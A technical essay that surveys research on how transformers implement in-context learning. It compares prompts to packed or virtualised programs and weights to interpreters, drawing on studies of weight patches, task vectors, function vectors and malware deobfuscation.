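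One test compared Gemma 3 1B, prompted for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, with a patched copy that had no context. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5 percent of tokens, or 100 percent with a more stable version of the patch. The method also worked on Falcon 7B, which has a different architecture, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

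The original result covered only the last token of a prompt. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every position and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that most large language models use. Its tests used a 5-layer transformer on sequences of 51 positions. Each position needs its own patch to the MLP matrices in each layer, so one such sequence needs 255 patches.

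### One patch for each token

The patch in the worked example is exact for a token whose context-free attention output is $(1,0)$. Now let another token, whose context-free output is $(0,1)$, follow the same context. The patch does nothing for it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the context changes this token's attention output to $(1,1)$, the result should be $(1,2)$. The patched matrix gives $(0,2)$, the same result as with no context. Dherin and colleagues note that the smallest patch never affects inputs at right angles to $a$, and they call this conservative. But it is the main objection to using the patch to save what the context set up, because the patch is guaranteed to be right only for the token it was made for, while a copy of unpacked code works on every input.

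The patch also can't replace running the model, because calculating $\delta$ requires the attention output with the context. For each token of the forecast, Goldwaser and colleagues ran the original model on the prompt and all the text generated so far, recorded its activations, and calculated a new set of patches from them. The patched copy therefore matched an answer the original model had already computed.

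An analyst might still hope to read one patch and infer what the context would do to other tokens. But the first token could equally have had this patch:

$$M' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

It also turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,2)$, so it is just as exact for the first token, but it adds $(0,2)$ for the second token, where $M$ adds nothing. The two patches differ on the second token because of how we chose them, and neither contains information about what the context does there. We also choose which layers to patch. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the context's whole effect. They spread the patches over all the layers partly to keep each one small. So a patch in layer 5 is not evidence that the model stored anything there.

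Packers that repack their code after use pose a similar problem, because each saved copy covers only part of the program. An analyst can still combine the copies, because capturing one function doesn't change another. Patches for different tokens, however, all change the same matrix, so combining them can require a compromise.

Two tokens cause no trouble in the example. The second needs a patch that turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$, and adding this to the first patch gives a matrix that is exact for both:

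$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A third token might have the context-free output $(1,1)$ and be unaffected by the context. The combined patch should add nothing for this token, but it adds $(1,2)$. No matrix is right for all three tokens, because a matrix that adds $(0,2)$ for $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ for $(0,1)$ must add their sum for $(1,1)$. In general, a fixed patch is exact only if $W\delta$ depends linearly on $a$, and we have no reason to expect that with softmax attention.

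Dherin and colleagues reply by settling for an approximation. They collect many tokens with context-free outputs $a_k$ and context vectors $\delta_k$, and choose the fixed patch with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_M \sum_k \lVert M a_k - W\delta_k \rVert^2, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_k W\delta_k\, a_k^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For the three tokens, the best patch is

$$M = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

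The compromise adds $(-0.33, 1.33)$ for the first token instead of $(0,2)$, $(0.67, -0.67)$ for the second instead of $(1,0)$, and $(0.33, 0.67)$ for the third instead of nothing. It is wrong for all three tokens, including the first two, which had an exact patch before the third was added.

They tested such patches on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, fitting each patch to between 1 and 100 inputs and testing it on 100 others. Patches fitted to only a few inputs worked much better on those inputs than on new ones. As the number of fitted inputs grew, this gap narrowed, and the patched model's predictions on new inputs approached those of the original model with its context. This is encouraging, but the test favours fixed patches because each input was just two numbers and the rule the model had to infer was itself linear. A prompt that teaches "antonym" has to work for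 thousands of words that have no such simple relationship to one another.

### An exact equivalence is not an explanation

Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never calculates the patch when a model answers normally. The patched model is a different computation with the same output. Their theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. An untrained model can't learn French from "hot → chaud, day → jour", yet there is still a patch that exactly reproduces the effect of those words on its output. The existence of a patch therefore can't explain why trained models learn from examples.

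They also connect the theorem to an older idea, that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent in which the model effectively fine-tunes itself on the demonstrations. If the context grows one token at a time, the patched matrix changes at each step, from $W_0$ to $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on. Each change has the form

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad h = \frac{1}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

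which is a step of gradient descent on a loss $L_i$. But they acknowledge that this form is only algebra, because any sequence of matrices fits it. The same is true of numbers. In the sequence 3, 7, 2, the first step is gradient descent with step size 1 on the loss $-4w$, and the second is gradient descent on the loss $5w$. The sequence isn't learning anything, because we chose each loss afterwards to produce the step we already had.

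The idea has more substance when the loss measures errors on the demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2023 that simplified transformers trained on linear regression learn to make updates based on such a loss. Dherin and colleagues give weights that produce one explicitly. Suppose the demonstrations are $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$, so the rule is $y = 3x$, and the new input is $x = 4$. Ordinary gradient descent might start from the model $y = \omega x$ with $\omega = 0$. The loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(\omega x_i - y_i)^2$ then has the gradient $-3 - 12 = -15$, so a step of size 0.2 changes $\omega$ to 3 and the prediction to 12.

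An attention layer without the softmax can get the same answer. Let each demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ be its own value, with the key $(-0.2\,x_i, 0)$, and let the new input $(4,0)$ be its own query. The two attention scores are $-0.8$ and $-1.6$, and the layer's output is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix} - 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix} - 1.6\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-12\end{pmatrix}$$

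The next layer multiplies this by $(0, -1)$, which gives 12. With the right weights, a transformer can do a step of gradient descent as it processes its context. This calculation doesn't show that training gives language models those weights, or that a list of translations has a loss of this kind.

For softmax attention, Dherin and colleagues rely on an experiment. They put linear regression examples in the prompt of a trained one-layer transformer, and separately fine-tuned its MLP matrix on the same examples. Prediction error fell similarly in both cases, and the patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning. I take this comparison with real training as fair evidence that the small model does something like gradient descent, which the theorem alone could not show.

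Comparing patches between architectures can also be informative. Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text step by step into a fixed-size state. The theorem covers both designs. With attention, each further example changed the patch less than the one before, until the changes approached zero. The changes stayed erratic with the recurrent network, which may help explain why such networks are worse at learning in context.

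### Turning instructions into fixed patches

Most of the same researchers tried fixed patches on a real language model in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025), which converted instructions into permanent changes to Gemma 3 1B. For each of a few examples, they ran the original model with the instruction and a patched copy without it. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the two models' attention outputs to get a fixed vector, and fitted a fixed matrix by least squares. They added both to the copy's weights, with adjustments for Gemma's architecture, before moving on to the next layer.

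Researchers often steer a model with a similar averaged vector. They average the differences between the model's activations on two sets of prompts and add the result to its activations in later runs. Mazzawi and colleagues show that this average is the best fixed vector in the least-squares sense, which helps explain why steering works.

Ten examples were enough for the patched model to add or multiply three single-digit numbers without being told which to do. Its best accuracy during fitting was 100 percent, matching the original model with the instruction. On translating single French words into English, with credit given for words of similar meaning, the original model scored 97.4 percent with the instruction and the patched model scored 92.7 percent without it. An instruction to rewrite toxic sentences reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.7 percent, and the patch reduced it to 6.2 percent.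 But the patched model's sentences were less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1 for the original model with the instruction.

The patch was much less effective when the model had to name a country's capital. The original model got 79.0 percent right with the instruction, and the patched model got 47.6 percent. The original weights already contained the capitals, so the patch must have failed to reproduce the instruction to retrieve them. Mazzawi and colleagues used only five examples for this task, and more might have helped.

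The most revealing test used information the model couldn't have known. Mazzawi and colleagues put an invented dictionary in the prompt, converted it into a patch, and asked the patched model for the entries. They first used the same wording as when they made the patch, such as asking what an entry "equals". Then they reworded the questions, for example by asking what the dictionary stored under a given key.

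| Entries in the dictionary | Same wording (% correct) | Reworded questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

When the dictionary had 32 entries, rewording the questions more than halved the patched model's accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the least-squares method can fit the structure of particular prompts. An analyst who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that the patch contained nearly the whole dictionary. Unpacked code can also mislead an analyst if the run missed some of it, but the captured functions still work when new code calls them.

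These experiments measured what the patched models do, but the third view also requires that someone can read a patch, for example by telling from the matrix alone that it replaced an instruction to translate from French. Goldwaser and colleagues suggest that rank-one patches should be easy to interpret because they change a matrix as little as possible. But an exact patch consists of the two vectors $W\delta$ and $a$. The analyst already has $W$, so reading the patch means understanding an activation and a difference between activations. The conversion therefore doesn't remove the disanalogy that Nanda noted, because there is still no reference for what a network's vectors mean.

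An analyst can at least study a fixed patch with the methods for reading weights, and can compare the original and patched models, which differ only by the patch. Kundu's sycophantic and honest models allowed the same kind of comparison, but with only three pairs. Researchers could use Mazzawi and colleagues' method to make hundreds of patches from known instructions and test whether a person or a language model can match each patch to its instruction without running the original or patched model.

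## The view that the prompt is a program and the model its interpreter

Unpackers can copy a program's original code only if it appears in memory at some point. In some malware it never does, because a virtualisation obfuscator, such as VMProtect or Code Virtualizer, has translated the machine code into bytecode, a list of instructions in a private language, and added an interpreter to run it. The processor executes only the interpreter. *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (Rolles, 2009) explains that the original machine code is never restored, so no copy of memory will contain it. The bytecode doesn't trigger Renovo and similar tools either, because the interpreter only reads it as data.

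In the fourth view, a language model's weights are the interpreter, and a prompt such as "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" is a short program that the model runs without ever turning it into weights. If that is right, there is no reason to expect a fixed patch to replace the prompt, and the way analysts deal with virtualised programs is the better guide.

### Two ways to read a virtualised program

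An interpreter repeatedly fetches the next bytecode instruction, looks up the routine that carries it out (the handler), and runs that routine. A variable called the virtual program counter tracks the interpreter's position in the bytecode. Someone who reads the interpreter's code will find the handlers, but not the order in which the program hidden in the bytecode uses them.

Watching a program run isn't much easier. Coogan, Lu and Debray (2011), in *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software*, traced a toy Fibonacci program that originally executed 151 instructions. It executed 16,438 when protected with VMProtect and 223,053 when protected with Code Virtualizer. Most of these instructions belong to the interpreter's loop, which repeats for every bytecode instruction.

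Rolles's answer is to learn the interpreter first. The private language differs from file to file, so the byte that means "add" in one may mean "multiply" in the next. But each obfuscator derives its languages from a few templates. A skilled person therefore has to reverse engineer each obfuscator only once, and can then write a tool that recognises the handlers in new files and produces a disassembler for each. Ordinary compiler optimisations remove the remaining clutter. VMProtect, for example, has no AND instruction and builds one from NOR, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0:

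$$a \text{ AND } b = \text{NOR}(\text{NOR}(a,a),\ \text{NOR}(b,b))$$

Undoing such substitutions gives code close to the original. In Rolles's worked example, 16 steps that move numbers on and off a stack shrink to a single subtraction. Rolles does not report how often the method succeeds across a set of programs.

Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators*, automated the analysis of the interpreter. Their tool, Rotalumé, records every instruction in a run, uses taint tracking to find the memory that holds the bytecode, and works out what each bytecode instruction does. It succeeded on programs protected with VMProtect and Code Virtualizer. It did less well on Themida, an obfuscator that also virtualises an unpacking routine. Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2015) report in *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable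 Code* that Rotalumé recovered only that routine automatically, and that the application itself had to be analysed by hand.

Coogan and colleagues avoid this dependence by ignoring the interpreter's structure. Malware has to make system calls to have any effect, so they start from the arguments of those calls and work backward through the trace, keeping the instructions that contributed to the arguments' values. They disregard how the program calculated the addresses it read from, because following those calculations would lead into the interpreter's own lookups and keep far too many instructions. They then add back the branches whose direction depended on a comparison.

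On six test programs protected with VMProtect, the method found 38 to 75 percent of the original instructions and removed at least 95 percent of the added ones. With Code Virtualizer, it found more of the original instructions, 61 to 93 percent, but removed only 54 to 92 percent of the added ones, because that obfuscator mixes its own values with the program's. The method reduced the VMProtect version of the Fibonacci program from 16,438 instructions to 167, of which 63 matched the original.

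Yadegari and colleagues track values forward from the inputs and backward from the outputs, simplify the trace, and map the program's branches and loops. For four obfuscators, the maps were on average 81 to 87 percent similar to those of the original programs, compared with 8 to 23 percent before the analysis.

Their method has to avoid simplifying too much. Suppose the program calculates factorials and the traced run had the input 3. Every multiplication in that run involves known numbers, so a thorough simplifier would reduce the program to "write 6". That is correct for the run, but the analyst would learn nothing about factorials from it. To prevent this, they don't carry known values past a branch that depends on the input.

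Newer work has made it possible to read the bytecode without running the program. In *Pushan*, Sudhir, Basque and colleagues (2026) label each visit to a handler with the current value of the virtual program counter. Two additions in the hidden program then count as separate steps, although the same handler performs both. For 999 of 1,028 protected targets, this method yielded a map identical in structure to the original. The researchers also scored the results that Yadegari and colleagues had released, using a measure of similarity they found more accurate than the older one, and the best result scored 53 percent.

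This success depends on having the bytecode in the malware's file and a single counter that marks the interpreter's place in it. A language model's weights don't contain the prompt, and each token in a transformer can draw on the whole prompt at once.

### The same shortcut in attribution graphs

Like the method of Coogan and colleagues, attribution graphs work backward from an output and leave out address calculations, in their case by freezing attention. In virtualised malware, many of these calculations belong to the interpreter, so leaving them out helps isolate the hidden program. The omission is more serious in a transformer, because the prompt helps determine where every head attends. If the prompt is a program, freezing attention may remove part of the program along with the interpreter. On the fourth view, explaining where the heads attend is therefore part of reading the program.

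### Proofs that one transformer can run any program

Several proofs show that a transformer can act as an interpreter, as the comparison requires. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives an early construction, in which a transformer run in a loop executes programs for gradient descent, including one that trains a small neural network.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved the most general result. They constructed one transformer of fixed size such that, for any function a computer can calculate, some finite prompt makes the transformer calculate it for every input. The vocabulary has just 23 tokens. Programs operate on two tapes, A and B, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. The instructions move along a tape, write a bit, jump if the current cell holds a particular bit, or halt. In this language, the following program flips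 a bit:

`AR A?+++@ A1 # A0 #`

The input consists of a marker and then the bit. `AR` moves right along tape A, from the marker to the bit. `A?+++@` jumps three instructions ahead if the bit is 1. If it is 0, there is no jump, so `A1` writes 1 and `#` halts. After a jump, `A0` writes 0 and the last `#` halts. Now exchange the two writing instructions:

`AR A?+++@ A0 # A1 #`

This program returns the bit unchanged. Both programs contain the same ten tokens and run on the same weights. An analyst who understood every weight would know what each token does and could work out the result of either program after seeing it, but couldn't tell from the weights which of the two a user will type.

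The transformer writes out each instruction as it executes it and reconstructs the tapes from this record, so its output grows with the length of the calculation. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes $t$ steps, the transformer needs on the order of $t \log t$ output tokens. The prompt's length depends on the function but not on the input. The prompt can still be long. Translating a two-tape Turing machine with 100 states, not counting the halting state, takes 2,701 instructions, and those that are jumps take several tokens each.

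The proof also replaces softmax with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and its basic version assumes exact arithmetic. A second version needs only on the order of $\log(n+t)$ bits for an input of length $n$. However, the proof guarantees only that competing attention scores differ by about $1/I^5$, up to a constant factor, when the text has $I$ tokens. For 10,000 tokens this is $10^{-20}$, while standard 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about $10^{-16}$.

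Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the softmax and accept an approximation in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*. They first show that, for any continuously differentiable function $f$, a single attention head can approximate functions of the form $f(w^\top x - y)$ to any desired precision. This form covers gradient descent for linear regression, which uses the errors $w x - y$, as in the earlier example of $y = 3x$.

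That head has weights suited to one algorithm. In their stronger result, the prompt chooses the algorithm, and one fixed module with two attention layers carries it out. *DeepThink* (2026) describes two limits of this result: the emulator covers only a finite library of algorithms, each of which an attention layer could implement, and its weights depend on the class of functions, the accuracy, and the number of steps a prompt may chain together, all chosen beforehand. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* extends the approach by proving that prompts for simple "subprograms" can make the same fixed transformer run them in sequence. It describes "prompts as programs", which is almost word for word the fourth view.

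A prompt can contain a neural network. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the prompt supplies the weights of a "virtual" network as outer products, and a fixed transformer runs that network. The prompt needs at most as many tokens as the sum of the weight matrices' ranks, so a network with three matrices of rank 10 would need no more than 30. The matrices must be built from a limited set of vectors, and the transformer generates at least one token per layer for each item of data. An analyst who fully understood the transformer would still need to interpret the network in the prompt.

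### What the proofs leave open

Researchers chose the weights in these constructions to make the proofs work, and training may never produce anything similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, separates the question of what transformers can represent from the question of when a pretrained transformer actually runs a learning algorithm.

The difference matters even for linear regression. Akyürek and colleagues showed by construction that transformers can do gradient descent on this task. But *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) cites an experiment in which researchers compared each layer of a trained 12-layer transformer with the steps of possible algorithms, and found that it was closer to Newton's iteration. Newton's iteration squares the remaining error at each step, so an error of 0.5 falls to about 0.004 in three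 steps. Gradient descent typically reduces the error by a constant factor, so if it halved the error each time, three steps would leave about 0.06. Both methods eventually reach the same answer, but an analyst who relied on the construction would have described the wrong method.

Universality would also limit what anyone could predict from a prompt. If a trained model could run every program, as Qiu and colleagues' transformer can, no method could determine for every prompt whether the model would ever finish, since such a method would solve the halting problem. Real models have limited context and finite precision, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to them, but running the model may still be the only practical way to find out what a long prompt does.

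### The program that the prompt doesn't spell out

Reading the weights is still useful. Rolles's method begins with a thorough understanding of the interpreter, which the analyst can reuse for every later file from the same obfuscator. Similarly, a complete account of a language model's weights would apply to all prompts, though it wouldn't describe what any particular prompt does.

The analyst of a language model also has an advantage, because the prompt is usually in plain language. Anyone can see that "hot → chaud, day → jour" is about French. But examples don't fully specify a program. For the prompt "2, 2 → 4; 3, 5 →", the answer is 8 if the rule is addition and 15 if it is multiplication. An ordinary interpreter would reject this prompt as containing no instructions, but a language model will continue it. Since the prompt doesn't settle the rule, the model's preference between the two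 answers has to come from its weights.

This is a serious objection to the fourth view. Training strongly biases a model towards some programs over others. The prompt "hot → cold, day → night" fits countless rules, including "give the opposite, except that 'big' becomes 'purple'", yet a competent model answers "big" with "small". Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs no such bias because its prompts specify every step.

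How much the preferences explain depends on how many programs they leave open. Suppose training had left a model with 256 equally likely tasks. The prompt would need to supply only eight bits to select one, and an analyst who had found all 256 in the weights would already understand most of what the model could do. If the prompt sets out a long procedure that nobody has used before, the weights supply the meaning of each step and the prompt supplies nearly everything else. The proofs show that both cases are possible for a transformer, but not which one describes a trained model given a few examples.

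### Asking another model what the activations contain

An analyst who can't tell from the prompt which rule a model is using could try to read the rule from the run-time state. In the LatentQA approach, a language model answers ordinary-language questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) develops this into a general tool called an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input along with a question, such as which task that model is doing. The oracle in effect learns a reference for what the vectors mean, which Nanda found missing when comparing models with software.

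The oracle is trained to answer conversational questions about activations, make yes-or-no classifications, and predict the text before or after the point where the activations were recorded. The last task needs no labels, so it can use very varied text. The number of activation vectors and the layers they come from also vary during training, so that one oracle can handle different requests.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found problems with both the conversational dataset and the text-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, training text that the studied model produced, and a stronger injection of the activations into the oracle. It describes these changes as only a partial fix.

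An oracle trained to predict nearby text could learn to recover the prompt from the activations and then guess the task from the prompt. On "2, 2 → 4; 3, 5 →", it might recover the numbers, guess addition for the same reasons as the model it is examining, and give the right answer without finding the rule in the activations. Agreement between the two models would then be poor evidence that the oracle can read the run-time state.

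*Activation Oracles* partly addresses this by testing the oracle on fine-tuned models. The oracle saw no activations from such models in training. The text does not state the answers, so an oracle that only reconstructed the prompt should fail. But these tests concern information that fine-tuning put into the weights. To test whether an oracle can read a program that the prompt set up, researchers could fine-tune a model to prefer multiplication, then give it some prompts that fit both rules and others whose examples rule one out. The oracle would have to name the rule the model goes on to use in each case, including cases where guessing from the text would give the wrong rule.

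## Does context select circuits already in the weights or build new computation?

The proofs that treat prompts as programs don't settle whether the examples in "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" activate a circuit learned in training or assemble a new procedure. Analysing the weights is nearly enough to explain the computation if the examples only activate an existing circuit, but if they assemble a new procedure, even a complete inventory of the model's circuits would leave out how the prompt combines them. Experiments so far mostly favour the selection of existing circuits, though they used tasks simple enough for researchers to trace the computation.

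### A circuit that demonstrations strengthen

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tests two rules for three-word sequences. In an ABA sequence the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. After the demonstration "lamp river lamp", the model should complete "cloud spoon" with "cloud". After "lamp river river", it should answer "spoon". The words are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help the model choose.

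*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a circuit for such rules. Abstraction heads in early layers turn words into variables such as A and B, based on which words repeat. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, much as ordinary induction heads continue a pattern of tokens. Retrieval heads in later layers then look up the word that the predicted variable stands for.

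Wessel examined how this circuit changes as the prompt includes more demonstrations. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads, is suitable because its accuracy on the ABA rule rises gradually, from 17 percent with one demonstration to 93 percent with four and 99 percent with ten. To score a head, Wessel copied its output from a prompt that followed one rule into a prompt that followed the other, then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the first rule's answer.

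Mostly the same heads ranked highest with one, two, four and ten demonstrations. Four symbolic induction heads, three abstraction heads and three retrieval heads were in the top five of their type at all four counts. The main change was in the size of their contributions. On the ABB rule, the score of the strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 with one demonstration to 7.4 with ten.

Wessel then used activation patching, which leaves the weights unchanged, to replace a run's activations with those from runs with ten demonstrations. In a separate experiment on runs with no demonstrations, Wessel added a function vector, which is a single vector made from the average outputs of the circuit's heads.

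| Gemma 2-2B | ABA (% correct) | ABB (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 17 | 57 |
| One demonstration, circuit's heads patched | 88 | 93 |
| No demonstrations | 1 | 8 |
| No demonstrations, circuit's heads patched | 56 | 73 |
| No demonstrations, function vector added | 86 | 89 |
| Function vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65 | 89 |
| Function vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13 | 29 |

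Without demonstrations, the prompt is only two words and doesn't indicate a rule. Patching 16 heads from an ABA run made the model repeat the first word more than half the time, and patching them from an ABB run usually made it repeat the second. The function vector largely substituted for the symbolic induction heads, but it was of little use without the retrieval heads, which turn the rule into a word.

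A patched run receives activations from a run that has already computed the answer, so the heads might have just transferred the answer. Wessel's controls make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 67 percent with one ABA demonstration and 18 percent with none. Symbolic induction heads patched from runs with entirely different words kept 69 percent of their usual effect in Gemma with one demonstration, about half in Qwen 3-4B and nearly all in Llama 3.1 8B. These heads therefore carry the rule largely separately from the words.

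Wessel concludes that demonstrations supply input to an existing circuit, and the evidence is good for these rules. It's less clear that the function vector works the way demonstrations do, because Wessel had to multiply it by 25. At its original size, it raised ABA accuracy to only 2 percent.

The rules are also very simple, since both amount to copying one of two words. On letter-string puzzles such as "a b c → a b d", Gemma's top-ranked symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but its top abstraction heads were different. That check did not include patching between runs with different numbers of demonstrations. The rankings were noisier in Qwen, where only one of the top five abstraction heads and one of the top five symbolic induction heads kept their places throughout. Because Wessel started with a circuit that others had already found, the study could not have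 found a task that has no circuit in the weights.

### Heads that serve many tasks

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) covered far more tasks in less detail. It compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads are those whose average output on a task helps the model do it even when the answers in the demonstrations have been shuffled.

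Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads seemed to reduce it too, but some heads belong to both groups. When the researchers spared the leading function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Earlier work had credited induction heads partly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than accuracy on prompts with demonstrations, and induction heads do matter for that earlier measure.

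This is awkward for anyone who hopes to read few-shot learning from the weights, since the induction head is the component whose rule researchers can read there most completely. Yin and Steinhardt also found their function vector heads using 26 tasks, then tested the effect of removing them on 19 others. The same heads evidently serve many tasks, so an analyst couldn't list the tasks from the heads alone and would also have to know which signals the heads can carry.

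*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates attention heads that recognise which labels are possible from heads that help choose the right label for the new input. It finds that induction heads contribute mainly to recognising the possible labels. Recognising a known task and learning a new one may therefore involve different components. Researchers can test this more easily in small models whose training data they control.

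### Recognising a trained task or learning a new one

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among states, and a table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The researchers drew $K$ tables at random and generated each training sequence from one of them. The model had to predict the next state without being told which table had generated the sequence.

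It can do this in two ways. It can store the $K$ tables in its weights and recognise which one produced the sequence, or it can count the transitions in the sequence itself. Suppose there are only two training tables, which differ only in how often state B follows state A: 90 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other. Now give the model a sequence from a new table in which B follows A half the time. After 100 such transitions, a model that counts will correctly give B a probability of 0.5. For a model that only recognises, the second table is now

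$$\left(\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.1}\right)^{50} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}$$

times as likely as the first, so the model will confidently give B a probability of 0.2. Recognition has the advantage when the sequence does come from a stored table, because the model then needs less of it to predict well.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. The counting circuit is a form of induction head that looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. The other circuit, which they call a task recognition head, computes

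$$v = \frac{f(s_0, s_1) + f(s_1, s_2) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad p = g(s_n, v)$$

The first layer applies $f$, which turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors into a task vector $v$, and an MLP layer $g$ combines $v$ with the current state $s_n$ to give the next-state probabilities $p$. When the researchers patched the task vector from a chain B sequence into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to B's transition table.

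The strategy depended on the number of chains in training. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised the tables, while those trained on more abruptly developed the counting circuit. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. The two circuits seem to compete to form first, because slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold. With enough further training, models that had learned to count switched to memorising the tables if they were trained on fewer than a second threshold, which the researchers estimate at about 7,000 chains. Above that threshold, the model seems unable to store and retrieve so many tables.

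For a model that recognises 64 chains, an analyst could in principle list the 64 tables and the rule for choosing between them. A model that counts has no such list, but its procedure is just as fixed, because the same circuit fills in and reads a new table for each new sequence.

An analyst can't always tell from the type of circuit whether context selected an existing computation or built a new one. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues found that the task recognition head could also handle new chains if training was diverse enough and the task vector had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a ten-by-ten table.

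Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found both recognition and learning in the same model in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, Markov chains, or linear regression. In each case, three main tasks made up 90 percent of the training data, and a varying number of minor tasks made up the rest.

They define a task vector $\theta_k$ as the model's average activation on long sequences from task $k$, minus its average over all the tasks. On trained tasks, the activation $h_t$ at position $t$ was approximately

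$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ closely tracked the probability of each task given the text so far. If the rolls made the first die three times as likely as the second and ruled out the third, the coefficients would be close to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

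In models trained on many minor tasks, the activations on new tasks lay almost entirely outside the span of the task vectors. The researchers then looked for directions perpendicular to that span whose removal hurt performance on the minor tasks. They suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. A loss above 100 percent means the model did worse than with no context.

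| Training data | Task vectors suppressed: main tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions reduced performance by 2 to 3 percent. This is strong evidence that the models used different internal signals for recalling trained tasks and learning new ones, although it doesn't show what computation produces the signals for learning new tasks.

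Adding minor tasks pushed the models from recall towards learning, but it also left less data for each task. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the model only delayed the transition. Scarce data per task therefore caused the transition here, whereas Gibson and colleagues attribute their upper threshold to limited capacity.

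Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models on word tasks that included antonyms and English-to-French translation. As demonstrations accumulated, the activations moved towards the vector for the task. When the researchers altered a task in an unnatural way, the activations stayed mostly outside the space of task vectors in all but one model. This suggests that a prompt such as "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" leads a model to recall a familiar task, but the researchers did not test this by intervening on these models.

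### Where a task vector no longer summarises the context

A task vector is useful only if the context can be reduced to a task and perhaps the last few tokens. Yan and colleagues constructed a case where it can't. They scattered the brackets of a balanced string, such as "(()())", among random digits and trained a transformer to predict the resulting sequence. Each string had 20 brackets, so there were 16,796 possible strings.

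The transformer learned this almost perfectly, but its activations never settled into a task vector. At positions where a bracket depended on a distant one, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The number of brackets still open explained only 16 to 42 percent, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97 percent, so the model was keeping track of the whole history.

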